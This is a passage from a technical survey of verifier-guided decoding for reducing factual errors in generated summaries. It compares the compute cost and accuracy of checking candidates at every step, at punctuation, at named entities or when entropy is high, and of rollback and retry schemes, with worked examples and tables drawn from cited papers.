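operations. The smallest generator and the verifier each have 1.23 billion parameters in this count, and the generator had six candidates on average. That gives 2.46 billion operations for the generator and 14.76 billion for the verifier, a total of 17.22 billion, or seven times as many as ordinary decoding. For an eight-billion-parameter generator with the same number of candidates, the total would only be about twice as high as without the verifier.

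These figures depend on the verifier caching the article and the shared prefix, so that each candidate adds one token. In the earlier example of a 50-token summary with three beams, the verifier reads the article once and processes 900 candidate tokens. The generator no longer writes the 22,050 temporary tokens.

The measured slowdown is smaller than the operation count suggests because the verifier can process all the candidates of a step in one batch. Each step then needs one pass of the generator and one of the verifier. If both models are the same size, we expect generation to take about twice as long, plus some time to pass data between them.

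| Generator | XSum, slowdown | XSum, added seconds | CNN/DM, slowdown | CNN/DM, added seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.8× | 3.10 | 2.9× | 3.74 |
| 3 billion | 1.8× | 2.33 | 1.6× | 2.72 |
| 8 billion | 1.4× | 1.93 | 1.4× | 2.44 |

An appendix to the paper gives a slowdown of about 2.4 times for the smallest generator, but the published times support the higher figures. The added time falls as the generator grows, even though the verifier stays the same. Larger generators may assign most of the probability to fewer next words, which leaves fewer candidates to check, or they may write shorter summaries.

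On a busy server, where batching offsets less of the extra work, the slowdown for a small generator could be closer to seven times than to three. The method also needs access to the generator's logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Scoring every candidate in one pass

A different design of verifier could remove the factor M. The verifier can read a prefix once and score every possible next token, just as a language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Rashid and colleagues built a verifier of this kind to steer text towards human preferences. They trained it so that the score of a prefix equals the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this holds at every step, the score of a prefix equals that of the best complete text it can lead to. On a summarisation dataset, generation took an average of 2.99 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for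 methods that score each candidate separately.

A one-pass verifier saves computation, but its scores are restricted in a way that could matter for facts. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) explain the restriction in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* by imagining a table of scores with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. The verifier summarises each prefix as a list of d numbers and computes each token's score from that list by a fixed linear formula. The table therefore has a rank of at most d, so all its rows are combinations of at most d basic patterns.

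This is enough for toxicity, because an insult is usually toxic whatever comes before it. Troshin and colleagues trained a one-pass verifier to imitate Deng and Raffel's, and it controlled toxicity and sentiment about as well. Their example of a hard case is a list of first and last names in which only matching pairs are allowed. Each first name needs its own pattern, so a list with more than d names exceeds the limit.

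Checking a summary resembles the hard case, since whether "Nicky" is correct depends on the article. The limit could be harmless in practice, because a verifier may not need exact scores for every possible name, but these experiments did not test faithfulness to a source. Harary and colleagues suggest saving time more simply by keeping the verifier unchanged and calling it only at punctuation marks or when the generator's uncertainty is high.

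## Checking only at punctuation, fixed intervals or named things

Many words in a summary carry little risk of a factual error, so a decoder could save computation by calling the verifier at fewer steps. Harary and colleagues suggest calling it at punctuation marks, at moments of uncertainty, or at the boundaries between units of meaning, where it may be more reliable. They did not test these ideas, and no study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested them on summaries. But researchers have tried similar rules on question answering, image captions and mathematics, and simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of the possible saving.

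### Rules for when to check

A *gate* is the rule that decides at which steps the decoder calls the verifier. Some gates depend on how uncertain the generator is, but the simplest depend only on the text so far:

- A punctuation gate calls the verifier at the end of a clause or sentence.
- A fixed-interval gate calls it after every *m* tokens, wherever they happen to fall.
- A gate for named things calls it when the generator completes a name, number, date or object.

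A full stop doesn't always end a sentence, since "4.5" and "Dr." also contain one. The detector in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) ignores full stops in decimals and abbreviations, and counts an English full stop as the end of a sentence only if whitespace follows. Many models attach the space to the next word, so the decoder may have to write one more token before it can detect the end of the sentence.

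A check at the end of a sentence often comes later than necessary. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) uses a grammar to work out when each claim in a sentence is complete. Excluding properties that a single word expresses, three quarters of the claims were complete before the last word, on average with 38% of the sentence still to come. Relations between things took longer to complete, because English often puts the last participant near the end. For example, the relation in "Atletico lost 1-0 to Charles" is not complete enough to check until "Charles".

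Names and numbers can also be checked with very little compute by looking them up in the source. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this after generation, rejecting automatic repairs that introduce a number, date or name missing from the source. The same lookup could run during generation. It would catch "Jeremy" if no Jeremy appears in the article, but it would miss "lost 1-0 to Charles" because the article mentions Charles as the scorer.

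### What skipping steps saves

Suppose the decoder scores M candidates at a share r of its steps and writes the other tokens unchecked. At two operations per parameter for each token, every token of output then takes about

2 · N(generator) + 2 · N(verifier) + r · M · 2 · N(verifier)

operations. The middle term is there because the verifier must still read the skipped tokens. It cannot judge "Former goalkeeper Nicky opened a school on Tuesday" without having processed the whole prefix. The formula slightly overstates the total, since at a checked step the verifier has already read the chosen token as one of the candidates.

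With six candidates and a verifier of 1.23 billion parameters, the totals in billions of operations per token are:

| Generator's parameters | Ordinary decoding | Check at every step | Check at one step in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 billion | 2.46 | 17.22 (7.0×) | 7.87 (3.2×) |
| 8 billion | 16.00 | 30.76 (1.9×) | 21.41 (1.3×) |

Checking one step in five saves 54% of the operations with the small generator and 30% with the large one. Checking even less often soon stops saving much more, because the verifier uses 2.46 billion operations per token to read the text, however rarely it gives a score. Reading alone doubles the total for the small generator and adds 15% for the large one.

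The saving in time could be greater because the verifier can process all the skipped tokens in one parallel pass at the next check. Checking one step in five therefore takes a fifth as many verifier passes as checking every step. If a pass takes equally long for the small generator and the verifier, this adds 20% to the running time instead of doubling it.

*MarginGate* (2026) makes a model's output reproducible by rechecking a similar share of steps, those at which the most likely tokens are nearly tied. It rechecked 18.56% of steps with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15.05% with a 14-billion-parameter one. These rechecks correct rounding effects rather than false statements, so checking facts could require a quite different share.

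The formula applies to a gate that opens just before a risky word, while the decoder can still choose between candidates. A punctuation gate opens only after the word is written. After "Former goalkeeper Jeremy opened a school", every candidate follows the wrong name, so Harary and colleagues' penalties would roughly cancel out. The decoder has to use the score differently. In beam search, it can drop the partial summaries that fail the check, as long as at least one passes. Otherwise it has to backtrack.

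### Going back to rewrite

An ordinary entailment model can check a complete sentence, whereas even a verifier trained on prefixes is weak early in a sentence. Checking at the end also means that the verifier scores one text instead of six. But by then the generator has already written any error, and a rollback has to delete the sentence so that the generator can write it again.

Suppose that each attempt at a sentence fails the check with probability q, independently of earlier attempts. The decoder always writes the first attempt, needs a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The average number of attempts is

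1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

At q = 0.15, the generator writes 1.18 times as much text as it returns. A q of 0.15 is realistic, since 12% to 19% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's sentences were unsupported in the experiments of Harary and colleagues. On XSum, a third of the one-billion-parameter model's sentences were unsupported, so it would write 1.5 times as much text as it returns.

With q = 0.15, rollback at sentence ends takes about 5.8 billion operations per token for the small generator, fewer than the 7.9 billion for scoring candidates at one step in five. For the large generator, rollback takes 21.7 billion, about the same as the 21.4 billion for scoring candidates. Rewriting uses the generator, so it takes more operations when the generator is larger.

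These totals assume that the verifier keeps its cache. A verifier that cannot keep one must reread the article at every check. With a 500-token article and a 20-token sentence, it reads 26 tokens for each token written, which takes 64 billion operations with a verifier of the same size. This is nearly four times the total for checking every candidate with a cache. The verifier may still be quick, because it reads the tokens in parallel.

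Waiting even longer to check increases the rewriting. If the decoder checks only at the end of a five-sentence paragraph, all five sentences are sound only 44% of the time, and the generator writes the paragraph 2.25 times on average. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. When a generator picks zeros and ones at random and only a string of ten zeros is acceptable, it takes an average of 10,240 generator calls if only complete strings are checked and 20 if every digit is checked as it is written.

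Verifier mistakes add more rewriting. If 15% of sentences are false, and the verifier catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the true ones, it rejects 20.5% of all attempts. The model then writes 1.26 times as much text as it outputs, and 3.8% of the sentences the verifier accepts are false.

More frequent checks give the verifier more chances to be wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that small errors in a verifier's scores can build up during generation until standard methods fail badly. Their algorithm backtracks at random, with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the generator, so it can undo a choice based on a mistaken score. They prove that this backtracking makes the algorithm more robust to verifier errors.

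The generator can keep writing while each check runs. *SentGuard* (2026), a system that checks responses for harmful content, estimates the delay for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces that each take 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing after every piece adds 0.58 seconds. If the generator keeps writing, only the last check adds delay, as long as writing ten tokens takes more than 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, the generator would write about two more tokens before each check finished, and a rollback would have to delete those too. A reader following the text live may also have seen the false sentence before it is deleted.

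Restoring the earlier state usually takes little computation, but some models save memory by keeping cache entries only for a sliding window of recent tokens. After a rollback, the window reaches further back, so the program has to recompute entries it had discarded. *ROM* (2026), which uses rollback to cut short needlessly long reasoning, lowered peak memory by 113 MiB on a model with a full cache but raised it by 546 MiB on a model with a sliding window, mainly because of this recomputation.

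### When the generator repeats the error

Greedy decoding always writes the same sentence from the same prefix, so a retry fails the same check unless something changes. Random sampling only partly solves this. In the earlier goalkeeper example, top-p sampling picks "Jeremy" 51% of the time, "Nicky" 35% and "Roy" 14%. Only "Nicky" is correct, so each retry has a 65% chance of a wrong name, and the decoder needs 2.9 attempts on average to get past that word.

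If the first attempt fails with probability q and each retry with probability s, the average number of attempts is 1 + q / (1 − s). The table uses q = 0.15 and also gives the results when the decoder stops after five retries and keeps the last one:

| Chance that a retry fails | Average attempts, no limit | Average attempts, five retries at most | Sentences still failing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
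| 15% | 1.18 | 1.18 | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 1.61 | 8.9% |
| 100% | never ends | 1.75 | 15% |

A limit keeps the running time under control, but when the generator is stubborn, most of the errors survive.

The algorithm that Botta and colleagues tested has such a limit. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the decoder deletes the last few tokens rather than just one, because an earlier token may already have made a correct continuation unlikely. It then replaces them with the most likely tokens instead of sampling, because the generator seems to make more mistakes after unusual beginnings. This improved accuracy at balancing brackets and writing tests for Python functions, but it could reduce factual accuracy, because the decoder will restore a rejected name like "Jeremy" if that name is the most likely one.

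Blocking each rejected word works better in that case. Once the decoder blocks "Jeremy", "Nicky" has a 71% chance of being picked, and if "Roy" comes up instead, the decoder blocks that too. The average number of attempts falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and the maximum is three.

### Checking every three tokens

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, use a fixed-interval gate to answer questions from the generator's memory. No source document is available, so a much larger model from the same family takes the place of the verifier. Their method works as follows:

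1. The generator writes three tokens greedily.
2. The larger model reads them in one pass. For each token, the program divides the larger model's probability by the generator's. It then averages the three ratios, giving earlier tokens slightly more weight.
3. If the average reaches a threshold, the decoder keeps the tokens.
4. If not, it deletes them and searches a small tree for replacements. It takes the generator's two likeliest next tokens, extends each with its two likeliest successors, and keeps the two paths that score best on the ratio. After doing the same for the third token, it keeps the best path.

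Suppose the three tokens are "Jeremy opened a". The generator gives "Jeremy" a probability of 0.49 and the larger model gives it 0.05, a ratio of 0.10. If the two models assign the same probability to each of the other words, the average ratio is 0.70, and a threshold of 0.8 would flag the passage. But if the larger model gives "opened" twice the probability that the generator does, the average rises to 1.03 and the wrong name passes. The search can also find a correct word only if it is among the generator's two most likely words at that point.

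The table shows the share of correct or truthful answers with greedy decoding and with the method. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems:

| Generator and larger model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Tokens regenerated on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 64.8% → 72.1% | 38.2% → 44.1% | 24.2% → 27.5% | 27.0% |
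| Llama-3, 8B and 70B | 72.4% → 80.8% | 43.6% → 47.1% | 81.4% → 85.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 54.0% → 64.6% | 45.5% → 54.7% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 37.6% |

Chang and colleagues write that the method regenerated only 10.1% of tokens on TriviaQA, but in their table that figure is for Llama-3 on GSM8K. The errors were less concentrated in a few tokens than Chang and colleagues suggest.

The gains are consistent, but the results do not include the larger model answering alone. That comparison matters because the larger model has to read every token anyway. Speculative decoding uses the same pair of models and produces what the larger one would have written. Unless Monitoring Decoding is faster or more accurate than speculative decoding, there is little reason to prefer it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot help with facts missing from the models' training data.

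On TriviaQA with Llama-2, the method took 113.78 milliseconds per token, 5.7 times as long as greedy decoding. Methods that generate and compare several full answers took 9 to 16 times as long as greedy decoding. The published throughput of 19 tokens per second is inconsistent with the method's reported time per token, because it implies about 53 milliseconds per token, or 2.7 times as long as greedy decoding. Chang and colleagues used one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The larger model needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they must have compressed it or stored part of it outside that memory, which would also affect the timing.

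Most of the delay probably comes from running the larger verifier model rather than from rewriting. If each of its passes takes ten times as long as the generator's, generating three tokens and checking them once takes as long as generating 13 tokens without checks, a slowdown of 4.3 times before the decoder revises anything. A fixed interval reduces the number of checks, but it cannot make up for a verifier ten times the size of the generator.

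### Checking each object in a caption

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, use a gate for named things. Their generators are vision-language models, which write about images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. The method, Verifier-Guided Decoding, works as follows:

1. The model writes a caption greedily while a simple program looks for names of objects. It tries names of several words first, so that it does not stop halfway through one.
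2. When a name is complete, a small classifier estimates the risk that the object is absent, mainly from the model's internal attention to the image.
3. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the model continues.
4. If the risk is higher, the decoder cuts the cache back to the point just before the name, blocks the word and its synonyms, and resumes greedy decoding from there.

Without the block, greedy decoding would write the same object again. Blocking synonyms prevents the model from replacing an imaginary "sofa" with a "couch".

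Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepts a chosen share of real objects in separate calibration data. The results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, come from two sets of images. The last column is from AMBER, the others from MSCOCO:

| Method | Named objects that are absent | Captions with an absent object | Words per caption | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
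| Greedy decoding | 15.4% | 50.0% | 101.2 | 51.0% |
| Accepting 90% of real objects | 9.7% | 34.8% | 101.8 | 50.8% |
| Accepting 70% of real objects | 4.6% | 13.4% | 104.5 | 38.2% |

At the milder setting, the captions mentioned far fewer false objects and almost as many real ones. With Qwen2-VL, however, the share of real objects mentioned on AMBER fell from 68.4% to 55.6% at the same setting, while the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.4% to 1.9%.

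The improvement was smaller on NoCaps, another set of 4,500 images, where Yang and colleagues reused the LLaVA classifier without retraining. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.90% to 7.89%. The decoder went back in only 661 captions and averaged 0.322 rollbacks across all captions. In 13 captions it reached the limit of 40, so blocking words did not always stop the model from naming one suspicious object after another. Those 13 captions must account for about 520 of the roughly 1,450 rollbacks, or over a third.

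A caption took 2.73 seconds on average, 1.6 times as long as the 1.69 seconds for greedy decoding. The method depends heavily on its classifier. When Yang and colleagues gave the classifier only the model's confidence in its words, the share of absent objects on AMBER rose from 7.8% to 8.5%, which is worse than not intervening.

This kind of gate suits captions, because a caption can leave out an object that isn't in the image and still be good, and most objects have few synonyms. But if a summary gives the wrong size for a parliament, blocking "170" still leaves every other wrong number available. Blocking a person's name for the rest of a summary could also do harm, because the same name may be correct in the next sentence. A decoder for summaries would probably have to block a word only at the position where it failed the check.

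### How far apart the checks can be

The most direct test of checking frequency used mathematics problems. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) divided solutions into steps at blank lines and varied the number of steps between checks. At each check, a verifier picked the best of several partial solutions.

A strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered about 88% of questions on a standard test correctly when every third step was checked. Checking every step gave about 87.5% and took four times as much computation. Over half of the verifier's scores had changed by less than 1% of their range after two steps, so many of the checks were redundant. A 3-billion-parameter model without special training in mathematics did best on the same test when every step was checked. Chen and colleagues conclude that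 a strong generator can write longer correct passages without help.

They also found that, with enough computation, a larger verifier used half as often reached a higher peak accuracy than a small one used at every step. For summaries, it might similarly be better to use the computation saved by a gate to run a more accurate verifier.

The comparison is limited because a step in these solutions is already a complete piece of reasoning, so the experiment compares checking every step with checking every few steps, not checking tokens with checking sentences. A solution also counts as correct if its final answer is right, while a summary is correct only if every statement in it is right.

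### The same error under different gates

Suppose the article says that Nicky's school opened on Monday, and the generator writes, "Former goalkeeper Nicky opened a new football school on Tuesday, and forty children joined the very first lesson." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the sentence has 20 tokens, and the error, "Tuesday", is the tenth.

The table assumes that the verifier is always right, that the decoder goes back to the last successful check or, for a named thing, to the start of the name, and that the first rewrite succeeds and has the same length. Checking every candidate prevents the error, so nothing needs rewriting:

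| Gate | Tokens written after the error before the check | Verifier calls | Tokens rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, six candidates each | 0 | 20 (120 candidates) | 0 |
| Every three tokens | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Names, dates and numbers | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| End of sentence | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Checking only at names, dates and numbers works best in this example because the error is a date. If Nicky had announced the school but not opened it, the false word would be "opened", and a program that looks up names and numbers would never check it. A verifier that reads the whole prefix might still detect the error at "Tuesday", but the decoder would then have to go back past the date to replace that word.

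Checking every three tokens leads to little rewriting, but the checks fall at arbitrary points such as "opened a new", where an ordinary entailment model is unreliable. The comma is a better place to check, and the decoder finds the error one token sooner there. However, it then deletes 11 tokens, because the verifier scores the whole clause and does not show which word is wrong.

A prefix verifier could reduce that waste. In tests by Harary and colleagues, training on prefixes also improved the verifier's accuracy on complete sentences, so one model could check both. It would check the sentence at the full stop and, if the sentence failed, score all 20 of its prefixes in one batch. The first prefix to fail should be the one ending in "Tuesday". The decoder could then keep the first nine tokens and rewrite 11 instead of 20, though this would require one more batched call to the verifier.

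## Checking only when the generator is uncertain

An *uncertainty gate* calls the verifier only when no token is clearly more probable than the others. The generator already computes these probabilities at every step. Unlike punctuation and names, which are convenient places for a check, they indicate whether the generator was undecided about a word.

Checking only when the generator is uncertain saves computation with little loss of accuracy if most errors begin at uncertain steps, measuring uncertainty takes little computation, and the verifier is usually right at the steps it checks. Researchers have built such decoders mainly for code and mathematics. For factual text, most of the evidence comes from separate studies of where hallucinations occur.

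### Entropy, top probability and margin

The most common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and log n if n tokens are equally likely. Two simpler measures are the *top probability*, which belongs to the likeliest token, and the *margin*, which is its lead over the second likeliest. The table uses the earlier goalkeeper example and two invented steps:

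| Text so far | Next token | Entropy | Top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former goalkeeper | Jeremy 0.49, Nicky 0.33, Roy 0.13, David 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Former goalkeeper Nicky | opened 0.35, launched 0.30, founded 0.25, started 0.10 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Former goalkeeper Nicky opened a school | on 0.96, in 0.02, for 0.01, and 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Margin and entropy can rank uncertainty differently. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the margin is zero and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 2.65.

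All three also depend on the *temperature*, a number by which the program divides the logits before it computes probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy after "Former goalkeeper" from 1.11 to 0.81. A gate with a threshold of 1 would then stay closed, even though the ranking of the names is the same.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning rather than wording. The program samples several complete answers and groups those that mean the same, so two answers that differ only in using "opened" or "launched" would go in one group. Generating the extra answers makes the method too slow to use at every token.

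### Early methods that act on doubtful text

Two methods from 2023 look for evidence when the model's confidence is low. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues presented FLARE, which writes a temporary next sentence. If any token in that sentence has a low probability, FLARE uses the sentence to search for documents and then rewrites it with their help. This is a kind of lookahead used to find evidence rather than to score candidates.

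In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues checked each sentence after the generator wrote it. Their system picks out important concepts, such as names and dates, and uses token probabilities to find the doubtful ones. It then looks up evidence for these and corrects the sentence if necessary before the generator continues.

Later methods respond to uncertainty in other ways. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) lists some that switch between a small and a large model, give difficult tokens an extra pass, or explore several branches once entropy exceeds a threshold.

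### AdaDec: looking ahead at uncertain steps in code

AdaDec, developed by He and colleagues, applies token-by-token lookahead only at uncertain steps. Before developing it, they marked the token at which the logic first went wrong in 46 faulty programs by DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. The median entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was 1.26 at those tokens and 0.03 at the other 2,889 steps. Where the model went wrong, the correct token was often its second or third choice.

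AdaDec learns a separate threshold for each model:

1. The model reads reference solutions to programming problems. At each step, the program records the entropy and whether the reference token was the model's first choice. For DeepSeek-Coder, it was at 161,856 steps and was not at 19,023.
2. The researchers discard most of the steps with a correct first choice, so that both groups are the same size.
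3. They fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the first choice is correct as 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁H)).
4. They try probability cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99, keep the most accurate one, p*, and convert it to an entropy threshold, (log(p* / (1 − p*)) − β₀) / β₁.

With invented values of β₀ = 2.2, β₁ = −2 and p* = 0.5, the threshold is 1.1. The thresholds in the final version of the paper range from 0.62 to 1.32, and they improved results by an average of 1.76 percentage points over a fixed threshold of 1.2.

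When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the decoder pauses and takes the three most likely tokens. It continues each one greedily (for five tokens in the main version) and averages the log probabilities of the candidate and its continuation. For example, a candidate with a probability of 0.4, followed by five tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, averages −0.73. A candidate with a probability of 0.3, followed by five tokens with probabilities of 0.8 each, averages −0.39, so the decoder chooses it over the first.

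In a published example, a program must check whether all the keys of a dictionary are in the same case. Greedy decoding produces code that treats every key as text and crashes when a key is a number. AdaDec pauses at an entropy of 2.20 and chooses "if", and the code it then generates checks the type of each key first.

### How often AdaDec pauses and what it gains

AdaDec pauses to look ahead at about 6.75% of steps on average. With three continuations of five tokens each, it generates about one temporary token per output token, compared with 15 if it looked ahead at every step.

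The first version of the paper tested eight models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. AdaDec solved 4.4 percentage points more problems than greedy decoding on HumanEval and 5.7 points more on MBPP. A three-wide beam search gained 3.7 and 5.8 points. The final version used stricter tests and added DevEval, which has tasks from larger software projects. These are the average times per problem for nine models:

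| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Added by beam search | Added by AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 6.4 s | 7.35 s (115%) | 0.75 s (12%) |
| MBPP+ | 2.9 s | 2.13 s (73%) | 0.32 s (11%) |
| DevEval | 20.4 s | 24.62 s (120%) | 7.47 s (37%) |

Some of AdaDec's speed comes from writing shorter programs. In the first version, the average length of a small Qwen model's MBPP solutions fell from 341 to 171 tokens.

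He and colleagues did not test lookahead at every step, so it is unclear how much accuracy the gate costs. The closest comparison varies the threshold for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters on HumanEval+:

| Threshold | Steps with a pause | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 0% | 62.20% |
| 1.485 | 0.83% | 62.80% |
| 0.985 (learned) | 2.81% | 65.24% |
| 0.485 | 7.82% | 63.41% |

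The researchers attribute the lower score in the last row to unnecessary intervention. But that score differs from the learned threshold's by only three of the test's 164 problems, which could be chance.

The gate also misses more than its published scores suggest. For the larger DeepSeek-Coder, it predicts whether the first choice matches the reference with 91.05% accuracy, but always predicting a match would be right 89.5% of the time. The published scores imply that the gate opens at about 5.8% of steps and catches about 35% of the mismatches. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a different variable name, and the gate does better on the 46 serious errors. Its threshold of 1.13 lies between their lower quartile (0.63) and their median (1.26), so it would open for between half and three-quarters of them.

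### What carries over from code to facts

The gate could work for summaries. The entropy before "Jeremy" is 1.11, which is above a threshold of 0.985, so the decoder would pause there. But AdaDec's re-ranking would not help much, because it uses the generator's own probabilities. If "Jeremy" leads to the most fluent sentence, the decoder would still write "Jeremy". A factual version would need a verifier to compare the candidates with the source.

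The threshold would also need different training data. A reference summary may use "launched" where the generator gives "opened" a higher probability, and that would be an error under AdaDec's labels. Human annotations that mark where each unsupported statement begins would be more suitable.

A threshold may also transfer less well between factual subjects than between kinds of code. The best thresholds for two sets of data science problems were 0.974 and 0.918, close to the learned value of 0.985. He and colleagues therefore recommend learning a new threshold only after a major change to the model, such as fine-tuning. For factual questions, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends recalibrating the threshold for each subject area.

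### Branching more as entropy rises

Evans and colleagues replace the on-off gate with a gradual one. Their method, EDEN, is a beam search that tests more candidates when entropy is higher. For each partial text, the number of candidates is

B = max(1, ⌊B_max · H / log V⌋)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, B_max is the largest number allowed (5 in the main experiments), and the brackets mean rounding down. With the four-name vocabulary, EDEN would test four candidates after "Former goalkeeper" and one after "opened a school". It drops any partial text that can no longer beat the best score found so far, and keeps at most B_max of the others.

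With a real vocabulary, the formula makes branching much less likely. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 tokens, so the decoder adds a second candidate only when entropy reaches 4.7, equivalent to a choice among about 110 equally likely tokens. Calculating entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens would lower this threshold to 1.2. Even rare branching can add a lot of computation, because the decoder must continue every branch it keeps.

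The table gives the share of correct answers for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An expansion is one candidate added to a partial text:

| Task | Greedy | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN | EDEN's expansions (beam search: 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 27.4% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| HumanEval, code | 27.0% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
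| SciBench, science | 4.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

EDEN used half as many expansions as beam search on the easiest task but only 15% fewer on the hardest. The differences in accuracy between the two methods were within the margins of error. The researchers did not compare total running times, and they note that a varying number of branches is harder to process in parallel.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, adapting the amount of computation to entropy works better than using the same amount at every step. In the proof, the chance of a wrong choice is at most A · e^(−κm), where m is the computation used at the step. Uncertain steps have a larger A, because more tokens are plausible, and a smaller κ, because the tokens are harder to tell apart. For a fixed total amount of computation, the best allocation is m = log(Aκ/λ) / κ, where λ depends on that total.

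The proof assumes that this amount always rises with entropy, but it can fall. With A = 1 and λ = 0.1, m is 2.3 when κ is 1, 3.5 when κ is 0.2, and zero when κ is 0.1. Some steps are so hard that extra computation is wasted. For example, testing more names will not help if neither the generator nor the scoring method can identify the right one.

The proof also concerns finding more probable text, and Wan and colleagues showed experimentally that more probable text is not necessarily more faithful. EDEN can add a verifier's score to the probability. In a small test with a verifier for mathematical reasoning, adding the score raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 18 out of 50.

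### Where hallucinations begin

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) provides the best evidence that factual errors begin at uncertain steps. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people had marked the hallucinated passages, and recomputed the token probabilities for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

AUROC measures how well entropy separates hallucinated tokens from others. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Entropy scored close to 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated passage but only slightly above 0.5 on later tokens. Once the generator has written "Jeremy", it may add a matching surname with high confidence.

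This pattern suits a gate that triggers a check before the generator chooses a token, because the signal is strongest while the error can still be avoided. If the gate misses that token, later entropy is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The signal is also unreliable within a single response. Snel and Oh found that the score for first tokens varied widely between responses.

There seems to be no published count of how many hallucinated tokens have low entropy, but these results allow a rough estimate. Suppose an entropy threshold flags 20% of sound tokens, 64% of the first tokens in hallucinated passages and about 20% of the later ones. The 64% follows from an AUROC of 0.8 if the entropies of sound tokens and first hallucinated tokens form bell curves of equal width. The median hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. In a seven-token passage, an average of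 about 74% of the tokens would fall below the threshold, even though most hallucinations begin with a token above it.

The strength of the signal also depends on the model. In *CrossHallu* (2026), correct answers from Qwen2.5 mostly had entropies near zero, while the entropies of hallucinated answers were more spread out. For several other models, the two groups overlapped considerably.

### Uncertainty about harmless wording

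High entropy often means only that several continuations would be good. In the first table, the choice between "opened", "launched" and "founded" has higher entropy than the choice of name, although any of the verbs could be correct. An entropy threshold low enough to trigger a check at "Jeremy" would therefore also trigger one at the verb.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined low-probability tokens in models' written reasoning. Many were interchangeable openings such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just". Others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", expressed real doubt.

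Better models do not necessarily have less of this harmless variety. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 200 answers to each question to test whether varied answers indicate a lack of knowledge. Larger models solved harder programming problems but often gave many different correct solutions. The researchers concluded that the entropy of a model's answers was not a reliable sign of whether it knew the answer.

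When the gate triggers a check at a harmless choice, it wastes verifier calls, but the text is damaged only if the verifier makes a mistake. Suppose that one token in 100 begins an error, and that the gate opens at 20% of all steps and at 60% of the steps where an error begins. In 1,000 tokens it opens 200 times, and only six of those openings are at errors, but it still avoids 800 checks.

### Errors made with confidence

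Confident errors are a more serious problem, because the gate never calls the verifier on them. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly several times. They then changed the prompt, for example by presenting the question as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the new wrong answers.

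They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its margin and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its hallucinations. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

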